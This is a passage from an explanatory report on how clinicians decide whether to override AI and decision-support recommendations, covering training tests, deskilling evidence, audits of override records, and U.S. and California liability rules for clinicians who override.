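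Trainees also need practice in reading past the first item on the list. In a good set of cases, the right option is first in some, lower down in others, and missing from a few. The cases where it is missing are easy to forget and may be the most important. In the sepsis experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues found no significant difference in how often physicians chose a listed plan when the options were good and when they were poor, so the physicians seem not to have noticed when none was suitable.

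When the tool gives a ranked list, a doctor who decides first writes down a drug and then looks for it on the list. If it is second, the doctor compares it with the first. If it is missing, either the doctor or the tool has failed to account for something, and the doctor should find out which before choosing another drug.

The trainer should score the three kinds of case separately. Suppose a test has 20 cases, with the right option listed first in 12, lower down in five and missing in three. A doctor who always takes the first option scores 60%, which looks like mediocre performance throughout the test. Separate scores show that the doctor got all 12 cases of the first kind right and all eight of the others wrong.

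### A test with 20 cases

A hospital can test whether the course worked by giving clinicians new cases, some with wrong advice, and counting how often they override wrong advice and how often they override right advice. Suppose the advice is right in 14 of 20 cases and wrong in six. Dr Khan overrides five of the six wrong recommendations and two of the 14 right ones. Dr Lewis also overrides five of the wrong recommendations, but overrides ten of the right ones.

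| | Dr Khan | Dr Lewis | A doctor who always follows the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 2 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Right decisions | 17 | 9 | 14 |

The last row assumes that a doctor who rejects wrong advice then finds the right treatment, and that a doctor who rejects right advice always chooses a worse one. A test that counted only the errors caught would give both doctors 83%, even though Dr Lewis makes fewer right decisions than a doctor who follows every recommendation without reading the case.

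Dr Lewis's result is also about what guessing would produce. Someone who overrode 15 of the 20 recommendations at random would catch 4.5 of the six wrong ones on average, and would catch five or more about half the time. Dr Lewis's overrides therefore mostly reflect distrust of the tool. Dr Khan overrode only seven recommendations, and seven random overrides would catch five or more of the wrong ones less than once in 100 attempts, so Dr Khan can tell good advice from bad.

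Whether a doctor's overrides do more good than harm also depends on the tool. Under the same assumptions, they help when

(share of wrong advice overridden) ÷ (share of right advice overridden) > a ÷ (1 − a)

where a is again how often the tool is right. Dr Khan's ratio is 83% to 14%, or about 5.8, and Dr Lewis's is about 1.2. In the test, where the tool is right 70% of the time, a doctor needs more than 2.3. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, the figure is 19, and even Dr Khan would do harm by overriding at the same rates. The break-even point for Dr Khan is a tool that is right about 85% of the time.

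A test needs a higher error rate than the real tool has, because at the real rate it would take hundreds of cases to include six errors. Afterwards, the hospital should tell clinicians that it planted the errors and how often the tool is wrong in practice. Otherwise they may leave the course expecting 30% of the tool's advice to be bad and start to behave like Dr Lewis.

Six wrong recommendations are too few to score a clinician precisely. A doctor who would catch only 60% of errors in the long run still has a 23% chance of catching at least five of the six. The test can help identify someone like Dr Lewis who needs help, but it shouldn't be used to decide who may use the tool. It is more useful for evaluating the course, because thirty clinicians would make 180 decisions on wrong advice. These should preferably be spread over several versions of the test so that the result doesn't depend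 on the same six cases.

It also takes little time. Physicians in the sepsis experiment took a median of 106 seconds per case, so 20 cases would take about 35 minutes at that speed.

If clinicians record a decision before they see the advice, the hospital can tell whether a mistake was their own or the tool's. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* reports that physicians took the model's advice 64.3% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. In the earlier example of 100 patients, those rates would give about 88 right decisions, compared with 80 for the doctor alone and 90 for the tool alone. Training has to improve at least one of the two rates without making the other much worse.

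A better score after the course may only mean that clinicians have got used to the test. A hospital that can't train everyone at once can solve this cheaply by choosing at random who trains first, testing everyone once that group has finished, and then training the rest. The clinicians still waiting for training serve as the untrained comparison group that the trial in Pakistan lacked.

### Losing the ability to decide alone

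A clinician who can't choose a treatment without the tool has no basis for rejecting its advice, and regular use of the tool might gradually weaken the ability to choose without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor watches.

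Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared examinations performed without the system in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after. The share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). One explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the marks and searched less carefully without them.

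Critics offered other explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, nearly doubled over the same period, so doctors might have missed more simply because they were tired or hurried. He also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so it can't rule out such causes. The six-point drop is still large enough to take seriously, especially since a lapse in attention can set in much faster than a loss of skill.

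A loss of that size could make overriding do more harm than good. In the example of 100 patients, the doctor who overrode selectively made 92.2 right decisions, compared with 90 for the tool alone. If the doctor's own accuracy fell from 80 to 74, only the doctor might be right in three cases instead of six, and only the tool in 19 instead of 16. With the same override rates, the doctor would then make 88.9 right decisions, fewer than the 90 from never overriding.

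Clinicians can also learn from using decision support. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a tool that checked clinicians' work during real visits and showed red when it found a serious problem. Over time, clinicians who had the tool made fewer of the common mistakes even before it responded. Because the tool also supplied the measurements, they may partly have learned how to avoid its warnings, although its severity ratings did correspond to clinicians' ratings. The clinicians who most often left red warnings unresolved slipped back towards the end, perhaps because they had become inattentive.

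The order of work might explain why the colonoscopy system seemed to weaken skill while the primary care tool seemed to build it. The primary care tool responded after the clinician had acted, so the clinician kept practising and got feedback. The colonoscopy system marked suspicious spots while the doctor was still looking. In Manzey and colleagues' spacecraft simulation, people had trouble returning to manual control only after using the most automated of three aids, which carried out the repairs itself once they confirmed its plan. These findings fit the idea that people keep a skill by using it, but the three studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

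A hospital can test how well its doctors decide without the tool. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices learned to recognise cancerous white blood cells from 100 examples with feedback, practised with an AI system that was 94% accurate, and then judged 120 new cells without feedback or AI. A hospital could adapt the last stage by giving its doctors 20 cases before they start using the tool, and a new set every six months with the tool switched off. If their scores fell, it could schedule regular shifts without the tool, or have the software hide its advice until the doctor has entered a plan.

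Junior doctors need separate training because they may never have learned to choose a drug without the tool. A doctor who has prescribed for pneumonia only by accepting "Start amoxicillin" would not know what to give the woman with the penicillin allergy. Junior doctors should learn to choose an antibiotic reliably from the guideline before they get access to the tool.

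## Checking whether overrides help patients

Clinicians who do well on practice cases may still override badly on a busy ward, so a hospital also has to check how overrides affect real patients. Most hospitals start with the override rate because the software already counts it. But that rate can stay almost the same while overrides go from harming patients on balance to helping them.

### What moves the override rate

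Most research on overrides concerns medication alerts, which warn about problems such as allergies, drug interactions and excessive doses. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. A high rate may mean that clinicians ignore good warnings or that the software gives bad ones, but several largely unrelated factors also affect it.

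How often clinicians override alerts depends partly on how hard the alert is to pass and how rushed they are. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that, at one hospital, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1.0%. Of the 110 primary care physicians who replied to *A survey of factors affecting clinician acceptance of clinical decision support* (Sittig, Krall and colleagues, 2006), 80% said they were less likely to accept alerts when they were behind schedule.

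Override rates for the same alert can also vary widely between departments. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Emergency clinicians overrode 4% of these alerts and rheumatologists 57%. Much of the variation may come from differences between their patients, since clinicians overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had used such painkillers before and about 4% for everyone else.

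Even counts of overrides are unreliable. In a Seoul emergency department, the override rate calculated from the software's logs had been 61.9%. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, also read patients' charts and found a rate of 92.9%. Many physicians had deleted a prescription after an alert and then ordered the same thing again within 48 hours. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the hospital had changed its alert database and the second study covered alerts that physicians often overrode. Logs can also overstate overrides, since the chart reviews that Hussain and colleagues described found more acceptance than the logs showed.

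### When reviewers judge the overrides

A more informative study has pharmacists or physicians read the charts and decide whether each override was appropriate. In Poly and colleagues' review, the share judged appropriate ran from 29.4% to 100%, and it varied widely even for the same type of alert:

| Subject of the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
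| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drugs that are risky for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

These judgements do seem connected with harm. Five of the 23 studies looked for injuries caused by drugs, and all five found more after inappropriate overrides.

A hospital can't assume that another hospital's figure applies to it, though. Most of the allergy overrides in the review were appropriate. But in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, from two Saudi hospitals, allergy alerts were among those that clinicians most often overrode inappropriately. Clinicians there overrode 95% of all alerts and gave no reason for 37.7%.

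Some studies also drew most or all of their sample from clinicians who override often, so their figures don't describe a typical clinician. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* sampled eight overrides of interaction alerts from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and reviewers found 68.2% appropriate. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which concerned drugs that can harm the kidneys, 200 of the 300 sampled overrides came from frequent overriders, and 29.4% were appropriate.

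The Seoul study shows how a high share of appropriate overrides can hide a serious problem. Of the 382 alerts that Park and colleagues examined, only 28 were relevant to the patient. Physicians overrode 355 alerts, and the reviewers considered 340 of those overrides (96%) justified. That share was high because most of the alerts were irrelevant. Physicians responded correctly to only 13 of the 28 relevant alerts.

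The Seoul reviewers also often disagreed with one another before they settled on a verdict. Their kappa for the physicians' responses was 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The studies in Poly and colleagues' review had kappas from 0.79 to 0.97, perhaps because many gave reviewers detailed criteria for each type of alert.

These results for medication alerts may not hold for a tool that recommends a treatment. A medication alert warns about an order the clinician has already chosen, so overriding it means carrying on as planned. A doctor who overrides "Start amoxicillin" has to find another treatment, which may be worse. The tools' accuracy also differs. If 93% of alerts are irrelevant, as in Seoul, a clinician who overrides all of them will usually be right. Overriding every recommendation from a treatment tool that is right 85% of the time would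 mean rejecting a correct recommendation in 85% of cases.

Clinicians sometimes override an alert to postpone a decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 59.6% of the time, but in seven of every eight overrides they said they would first repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These clinicians might still have followed the advice later.

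### Errors fixed minus errors introduced

The most useful measure is the number of errors that clinicians correct by overriding, minus the number they introduce. If F is the number of wrong recommendations that clinicians replace with a right decision, and S is the number of right recommendations they replace with a wrong one, then

net effect of overriding = F − S

Suppose that a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 850 are right and 150 are wrong. The hospital measures what clinicians do with them, retrains the clinicians, and measures again on another 1,000 with the same mix:

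| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations overridden | 100 | 50 |
| Right decisions spoiled (S) | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 60 | 90 |
| Errors fixed (F) | 45 | 70 |
| Net effect (F − S) | −35 | +30 |
| Right decisions in total | 815 | 880 |
| Override rate | 16% | 14% |

Before retraining, clinicians overrode 100 correct recommendations. They chose something equally good in 20 of those cases and made the wrong choice in the other 80. They also overrode 60 wrong recommendations, but in 15 of those cases they chose another wrong treatment, so they corrected 45. The hospital made 815 correct decisions, compared with the 850 it would have made if everyone had followed the tool. After retraining, it made 880. The override rate fell only from 16% to 14%, so someone tracking that rate alone would have concluded that little had changed.

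The share of appropriate overrides is a better guide than the override rate, but it can still be misleading. Suppose reviewers judge 60 of 100 overrides appropriate, of which 25 corrected an error and 35 replaced one good treatment with another. The other 40 replaced a correct recommendation with a worse one. Most of the overrides were appropriate, but they made 15 more decisions worse than they made better. Reviewers therefore need to record whether the clinician's choice was better than the tool's, equally good or worse.

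The net effect of overrides compares clinicians who use the tool with a hospital that always follows it, so a negative net effect doesn't mean that the hospital should switch the tool off. Before retraining, the clinicians made 815 right decisions with the tool. If they would have made only 780 without it, the tool was already helping them. A hospital needs to count the right decisions without the tool, with clinicians free to override it, and with its advice always followed to know whether to improve the tool, the training or both.

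This count gives every error equal weight, as the earlier comparison of formats did. A hospital can weight errors by their likely harm, but it should also report the unweighted count, because people may disagree about the weights.

### Trials of AI alone and clinicians with AI

A trial can estimate the net effect of overrides by scoring the AI alone and clinicians with the AI on the same cases. If the clinicians score higher, their overrides did more good than harm.

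*From Tool to Teammate* reports a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed a diagnostic case, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4.

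In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) had nine primary care physicians write plans for 200 invented patients, then revise them after reading an AI recommendation. An automated grader checked whether each plan matched published clinical guidance. The scores for the Gemini models alone, without web search or other aids, come from a larger set of similar cases.

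| Trial | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Clinicians without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 90% | 82% or 85% | 75% |
| Goh and colleagues | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| Bergamaschi and colleagues | 72–83% (similar cases) | 70% | 50.5% |

In every row, clinicians with AI scored below AI alone, which suggests that overrides have a negative net effect, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the difference was not statistically significant. In Goh and colleagues' trial, physicians may have had no good advice to override because they asked GPT-4 poor questions. The researchers suggested this explanation, among others, but did not test it.

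In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) come closer to showing what clinicians do with the advice. They gave 101 American physicians six cases each, taken from real requests for specialist advice. The physicians' plans scored higher with AI than without it, but still lower than those of the leading models alone. The chat records showed that physicians left out good suggestions from the AI and proposed good steps it had missed. If they had added every suggestion the AI gave them to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their actual plans or the AI's.

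That result suggests physicians lost more by leaving out useful suggestions than they gained by filtering out poor ones. But the scoring favoured long and complete plans. Wu and colleagues note that their grader often counted a step as missing if the plan only implied it. Bergamaschi and colleagues point out that an AI faces no penalty for listing every test, while a physician has to consider time and cost. Some of the apparent errors may therefore have been reasonable decisions to do less.

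The net effect of overriding also depends on how good the tool's advice is. In the sepsis experiment, where the advice was usually poor, physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the tool alone. All these trials used written cases, so clinicians had little chance to learn facts the AI lacked, such as an unrecorded allergy. The net effect could well be better on a real ward than in these trials.

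Comparisons with unaided clinicians are more encouraging. In Bergamaschi and colleagues' study, physicians improved 25.5% of their plans after reading the advice and made 3.0% worse. The study had no comparison group that revised its plans without AI, so some of the gain may have come from a second look. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which GPT-4 raised 92 physicians' scores for managing patients by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, AI support raised correct stroke treatment decisions from 60.0% to 84.6% among non-specialists, but the gain for expert specialists was not significant. A hospital should therefore calculate the net effect separately for junior and senior staff.

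Better decisions don't always lead to measurably better health. The red-warning tool in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* was associated with a 12.7% relative reduction in treatment errors, as rated by physicians. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a later randomised trial of essentially the same system, by Agweyu and colleagues (2026), which also found better treatment plans but no significant drop in treatment failures within 14 days. Many patients recover despite a poor decision, so a hospital would need very many cases to detect the effect of overrides on recovery rates.

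### An audit of real decisions

A hospital can estimate the net effect of overrides on patients from its own records if it logs the advice, the clinician's action, and the reason for any override. It should also log the tool's version and whether the clinician placed the same order again within 48 hours.

Free-text reasons are hard to count, so the hospital needs categories. For the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, drew up six groups of reasons from 30 articles and from lists that six health systems and software companies supplied. The examples below apply them to the pneumonia tool:

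| AHRQ group | Reason for rejecting amoxicillin | What many such overrides might suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The advice does not apply to the patient | Allergy to penicillin | The record or the data feed is incomplete |
| It came in the wrong context | The doctor has not yet seen the patient | The advice appears too early |
| The clinician disputes the evidence | A specialist advised another drug | The decision rule is out of date |
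| The clinician is concerned about health outcomes | Likely side effects | The tool ignores earlier reactions |
| It conflicts with the patient's preferences or values | The patient fears a repeat of last year's diarrhoea | The tool should ask about preferences |
| It is inconvenient or not feasible | The pharmacy has run out | The tool needs stock data |

Boxwala and colleagues intend these groups for analysis and say their wording is unsuitable to show clinicians. Clinicians can therefore give reasons in their own words, and an analyst can assign the group later. The taxonomy lists "patient declines" with no explanation separately, because the analyst can't tell from it whether the problem was cost, fear or something else.

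Clinicians' stated reasons aren't always reliable, as the earlier figures on promised monitoring suggest. A category also can't show whether the override was right, so the hospital needs reviewers to judge that.

The reviewers should judge a random sample of cases without knowing which choice was the tool's. An assistant summarizes what anyone could have known at the time and lists the two treatments in random order. The summary has to include facts that only the clinician knew, but in neutral words. "The daughter reports that the patient's throat swelled after penicillin" is suitable, while "The doctor rejected amoxicillin because of an allergy" reveals which treatment the clinician chose. The assistant also leaves out what happened to the patient, since a bad outcome can make a sensible decision look foolish. Two reviewers then independently decide whether each treatment was acceptable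 and which was better, if either. A third reviewer settles disagreements.

The sample should include recommendations that clinicians accepted, with the tool's second choice as the alternative treatment, because an audit of overrides alone would miss the wrong recommendations they accepted. In the example, clinicians accepted 90 wrong recommendations before retraining, twice as many as they fixed.

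A very small sample can't reliably show whether overrides help patients. In the same example, the true net effect of the 160 overrides is −35. An estimate from 80 randomly chosen overrides would usually be within about 20 of that, which is close enough to show that overriding did harm. An estimate from 20 overrides could easily be off by 50, so the hospital might conclude that harmful overrides were helping.

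### Looking for clusters

Overrides that cluster around one recommendation, ward or date may reveal a fault in the tool. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues examined about 1,500 different alerts that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic, excluding warnings about drug interactions and allergies (*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, 2025). Eleven of the alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

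One of these alerts reminded staff to verify the medicines a patient took at home, and they overrode it 99% of the time. It appeared when physicians opened the medicine list before pharmacists had finished their part of the work. The physicians weren't disputing the advice, so retraining them would have achieved little.

Another alert warned that a patient lacked the right precautions against spreading an infection. Its overrides rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no software errors or recent software changes. But the clinic had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, and an alert that had caused little trouble before now interrupted people constantly. A hospital should therefore plot overrides over time and compare any jump with changes in policy as well as software updates.

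For the pneumonia tool, a cluster of allergy overrides among patients from one nursing home might mean that the home's records don't transfer properly. A cluster around one doctor is harder to interpret, because the doctor may need training, see unusual patients, or be the only one who has noticed a fault. Reviewers should read the cases before anyone draws a conclusion. The law may also limit how a hospital can use override records against staff.

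### Training the tool on overrides

A developer could also use overrides to change the tool automatically. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose treating each override as an expert's preference for one action over another, much like the choices between two answers that developers already use to train language models. They argue that overrides contain more information than those choices, because clinicians know the patient and the hospital can later see what happened.

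Overrides can be sorted by five reasons for disagreement. If the clinician knew a fact that the tool lacked, the developer should add that fact to the tool's data. If the clinician's judgement differed, the developer should change how the tool ranks treatments. Overrides caused by lack of time are not evidence about the quality of the advice, so the developer should discard those cases. If a local protocol required another action, the developer should add the protocol to the tool. Clinicians who lack the skill or confidence to carry out good advice need support rather than a change to the tool.

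Singh and colleagues' main example is a heart failure drug. Guidelines recommend it, but many primary care clinicians have never started a patient on it themselves. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians override the recommendation and refer the patient to a cardiologist because they are unsure how to use the drug. A tool that learns from overrides and gives each one equal weight will stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias, and would prevent it by giving more weight to clinicians with more skill in the relevant field.

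Whether this works depends on the weights. Suppose, as a simplification, that clinicians vote and the 15 who accept the advice are the skilled ones. They win 75 to 35 if each of their votes counts five times as much as an unsure clinician's, but lose 35 to 30 if each counts only twice as much, in which case the tool still drops the drug.

The proposed tool also estimates each clinician's skill, partly from how well its current model predicts their decisions. A clinician who is right when the model is wrong may therefore be rated as unskilled. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and propose testing the trained model against patients' outcomes. That test is difficult because clinicians may override more often for sicker patients, who would do worse under any treatment.

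Even accurate weights would not prevent every error. If the most skilled clinicians share a bad habit, the tool will learn it faster, which the paper calls amplification bias. The tool may also treat inattention as approval when it learns from clinicians who accept nearly every recommendation. Singh and colleagues have not yet reported results showing how serious these problems are in practice.

In the example of 1,000 recommendations, the clinicians' 160 overrides before retraining included 45 that corrected an error and 80 that replaced a right decision with a wrong one. A tool trained on all 160 would therefore have nearly twice as many bad examples as good ones. It would be safer to train it only on overrides that blinded reviewers had judged better than the advice, and to test the new version on past cases before any clinician sees it.

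If the tool wrongly stops recommending a treatment, the mistake would be very hard to notice afterwards. Clinicians can no longer accept or override the recommendation, so the override data can't show that dropping it was wrong. The override rate may even fall, which would look like an improvement. Singh and colleagues suggest monitoring recommendations the tool has stopped making and checking them against guidelines. A hospital could do this by asking for a list of dropped recommendations with every update and having its reviewers check a sample of the affected cases.

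## Legal protection and liability for the clinician who overrides

If a hospital logs overrides to check on patient care, a patient's lawyer can use the log in a lawsuit as evidence that a doctor followed wrong advice or rejected right advice. No U.S. federal law specifically protects clinicians who override a tool. A Senate bill from October 2025 that would protect their jobs has not become law, and California's governor vetoed a similar state bill in September 2026.

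### Blame in both directions

A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the clinician's care fell below the professional standard and that this caused an injury. The standard is roughly what a competent clinician would have done in the same situation.

If a patient dies, a lawyer can argue that the doctor should obviously have made the other choice, whether the doctor followed the advice or overrode it. Suppose the doctor in the pneumonia case prescribes amoxicillin as advised without asking about allergies, and the woman dies of an allergic reaction. Her family's lawyer will argue that a competent doctor asks about allergies before giving a penicillin, whatever the screen shows. Now suppose another patient has no allergy, the doctor overrides the same advice and prescribes doxycycline, and the patient dies because the bacteria are resistant to it. That family's lawyer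 will show the jury a screen that reads "Start amoxicillin".

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out how American law would probably treat such cases. In their analysis, what matters is whether the patient received standard care, and agreement with the tool matters much less:

| Tool's advice | Doctor's response | Doctor's likely position if the patient is harmed |
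|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Accepts | Protected |
| Standard care | Rejects in favour of unusual care | Exposed |
| Unusual care | Accepts | Exposed |
| Unusual care | Rejects in favour of standard care | Protected |

The legally safest course for the doctor is therefore to always give standard care and use the tool only to confirm it. Patients lose out if the tool's unusual advice is better than standard care. Under this analysis, the doctor who chose doxycycline is in a stronger position than the tool's single recommendation suggests, because more than one drug can be standard. If guidelines accept doxycycline for mild pneumonia, the override is defensible even though it turned out badly.

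Courts also see a skewed sample of overrides, because patients don't sue when an override corrects the tool's error. In the earlier example of 100 patients, the doctor who overrode selectively corrected 5.4 of the tool's errors and introduced 3.2 new ones, on average. A doctor who stopped overriding to avoid lawsuits over the new errors would leave ten patients with the wrong treatment instead of about eight, and any of those ten might sue too.

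### How mock jurors judge the doctor

Juries may not reason the way legal scholars expect. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this with 2,000 American adults. Each read one of four versions of a case in which an AI system recommended standard or unusual treatment and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the physician's decision harmed the patient.

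When the advice was standard, participants judged physicians who accepted it less harshly than those who rejected it, as the legal analysis predicts. But when the advice was unusual, rejecting it and giving standard care did not similarly reduce how harshly participants judged physicians. Participants apparently took the AI's advice as some evidence of what a reasonable doctor would do, even when it departed from normal practice. People now have far more experience of AI than they did in 2021, so jurors' views may have changed.

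Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked more than 1,300 American adults to act as jurors. A radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer, and the patient was suing. The researchers varied what the participants read about AI, and some participants also learned how often the AI's result was wrong. The table gives the share who sided with the patient:

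| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, with its error rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, with its error rate | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When a radiologist overrode the AI by calling a flagged scan normal, the share of people siding with the patient was about 17 points higher in one case and 14 points higher in the other than when there was no AI. When the radiologist agreed with the AI, the share was only six and two points lower than with no AI, and those differences could easily be due to chance.

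In the brain bleed case, the share of participants siding with the patient fell by 24 percentage points once they knew how often the AI raised false alarms. Without that information, they may have assumed that a flag on the scan was nearly always right. Knowing the error rates had a much smaller effect in the cancer case.

This experiment covers only half of the double bind, because no radiologist in it harmed a patient by following a false alarm. It also concerns images with a right answer, whereas a doctor who chooses one acceptable antibiotic over another may get more sympathy.

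In a follow-up study in *Nature Health* (2026), about three-quarters of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, with the AI's result available. Just over half did so when the radiologist had read the scan alone first and then again with the AI. Deciding before seeing the advice has some support as a training method, and it may also help a clinician in court.

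These percentages don't measure the chance of losing a real case, because the participants read a short text and decided alone, whereas jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims also end before reaching a jury.

### The Right to Override Act

The *Right to Override Act*, which Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate on October 9, 2025, would protect the job of a clinician who overrides a recommendation. However, the bill states that nothing in it protects a professional from a malpractice or negligence claim over an override.

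The bill covers almost anyone who employs or pays health professionals, including hospitals, insurers, government bodies and school nurses' offices. It protects home health aides, insurers' staff who decide whether to approve coverage, and doctors who have admitting privileges at a hospital but are not its employees. Its definition of a tool includes both software based on clinical guidelines and models trained on data, so the Rotterdam antibiotic tool would count if an American hospital used it.

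Each employer would need a policy that lets clinicians override a tool "in a timely manner" when they judge that overriding it is appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. The employer would have to tell clinicians which tools it uses and that they may override them. It would also have to train them in how each tool was developed, how to use it, when and how to override it, and where it may be biased or limited. A committee that included any union representing the clinicians, and at least as many non-managers as managers, would meet every quarter to review how the policy was working.

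The bill has no exception for dangerous orders, which could create legal problems for hospitals that use hard stops. A doctor who wants to give warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole could argue that an override is not timely if it requires waiting for a pharmacist. An outright block on brivudine for a chemotherapy patient would be even harder to defend if it counts as a tool's output, because the clinician could not override it at all.

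The bill would prohibit employers from retaliating against a clinician for an override that the policy allows. Retaliation includes dismissal, a worse schedule, a poor performance review and the loss of admitting privileges. The bill would also protect staff who complain about violations or discuss them with a colleague.

Protection depends on what the clinician judged appropriate at the time. If a nurse examines a patient, sincerely but wrongly decides that a sepsis alert is mistaken, and overrides it, the nurse would seem to be protected even if most nurses would have known better. The family could still sue. A nurse who closed the alert without reading it would have a weaker claim to protection, having made no judgement about the patient.

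The employer's policy would have to prohibit sharing override data about an individual clinician, or about a group so small that its members could be identified. There are exceptions for telling patients about decisions in their own care and for legal proceedings, including malpractice cases, so a jury could still see the override log.

Employers could still review how well their tools perform, so the audit described earlier would remain possible. But the bill does not define "sharing", so a hospital that passed named records to a panel of reviewers might break the rule. Removing clinicians' names first would be wise. Identifying a doctor who overrides far more than colleagues, and offering that doctor training, would be harder to do without risking a breach.

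The health department's Office for Civil Rights would enforce the rules on policies, training and committees. The Labor Department would handle retaliation, with penalties of up to $76,987 per violation and $769,870 for repeat violations. Clinicians could sue for lost pay or up to three times their damages, plus statutory damages of $5,000 to $20,000 for each punishment over an override. An employer could not use an arbitration agreement signed in advance to keep such a case out of court.

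For complaints to the Labor Department, the bill uses the same burden of proof as the law that protects airline whistleblowers. The worker must show that the protected act contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the worker anyway.

The Senate referred the bill to its health committee the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

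### California's AB 2575

California came closer to passing such a law. Assembly Member Liz Ortega introduced AB 2575 in February 2026, and legislators amended it so often that descriptions of it differ. For example, the summary at the top of GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) mentions a notice to staff about overriding that is not in the final text on the same page.

| Version | What staff would learn | Ban on retaliation | Failure to override as a complete defence |
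|---|---|---|---|
| April 23 | Written notice about each tool, including that they may override it | Yes | Barred |
| June 18 | A list of tools and facts about them, on request | Yes | Barred |
| Final, September 4 | No requirement | Yes, with more exceptions | Barred, with more exceptions |

According to the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), the April notice would have told workers that they could override a tool if they judged this appropriate for the patient or necessary to meet the standard of care or comply with the law. The June text, in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026), removed that notice and would have let staff ask for summaries of how each tool worked and how its developer had tested it. The final version removed these disclosures too.

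Every version of AB 2575 included the liability clause. If a patient sued a developer or hospital over a tool's advice, the clause would have barred the defendant from arguing that the clinician's failure to override was a "superseding cause". A superseding cause is a later event that breaks the link between a defendant's mistake and the injury, and so ends the defendant's liability. California law already stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

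Developers could still have argued that others shared the blame. Suppose a tool recommends a drug at ten times the right dose, a doctor orders it, and the patient suffers permanent injury. The developer could not have claimed that the doctor's failure to notice the error was a superseding cause that ended the developer's responsibility. But it could have argued that the doctor was 60% at fault, or that it had clearly warned the hospital about the tool's limits. A court might reject the superseding-cause argument even without the clause, because a doctor who follows a tool's advice is doing what its developer expected.

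The clause also did not apply to malpractice suits against individual licensed clinicians who provide care. It would have made it harder for companies to put all the blame on the clinician, but it gave the clinician no immunity.

### The nurses' case and the hospitals' objection

The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill. Its president, Sandy Reding, said in National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* that "every day, nurses catch the errors that would otherwise reach the bedside". The union argued that nurses would keep catching them only if they could reject unsafe advice without fear of retaliation, and that companies should not be able to scapegoat nurses who used their tools.

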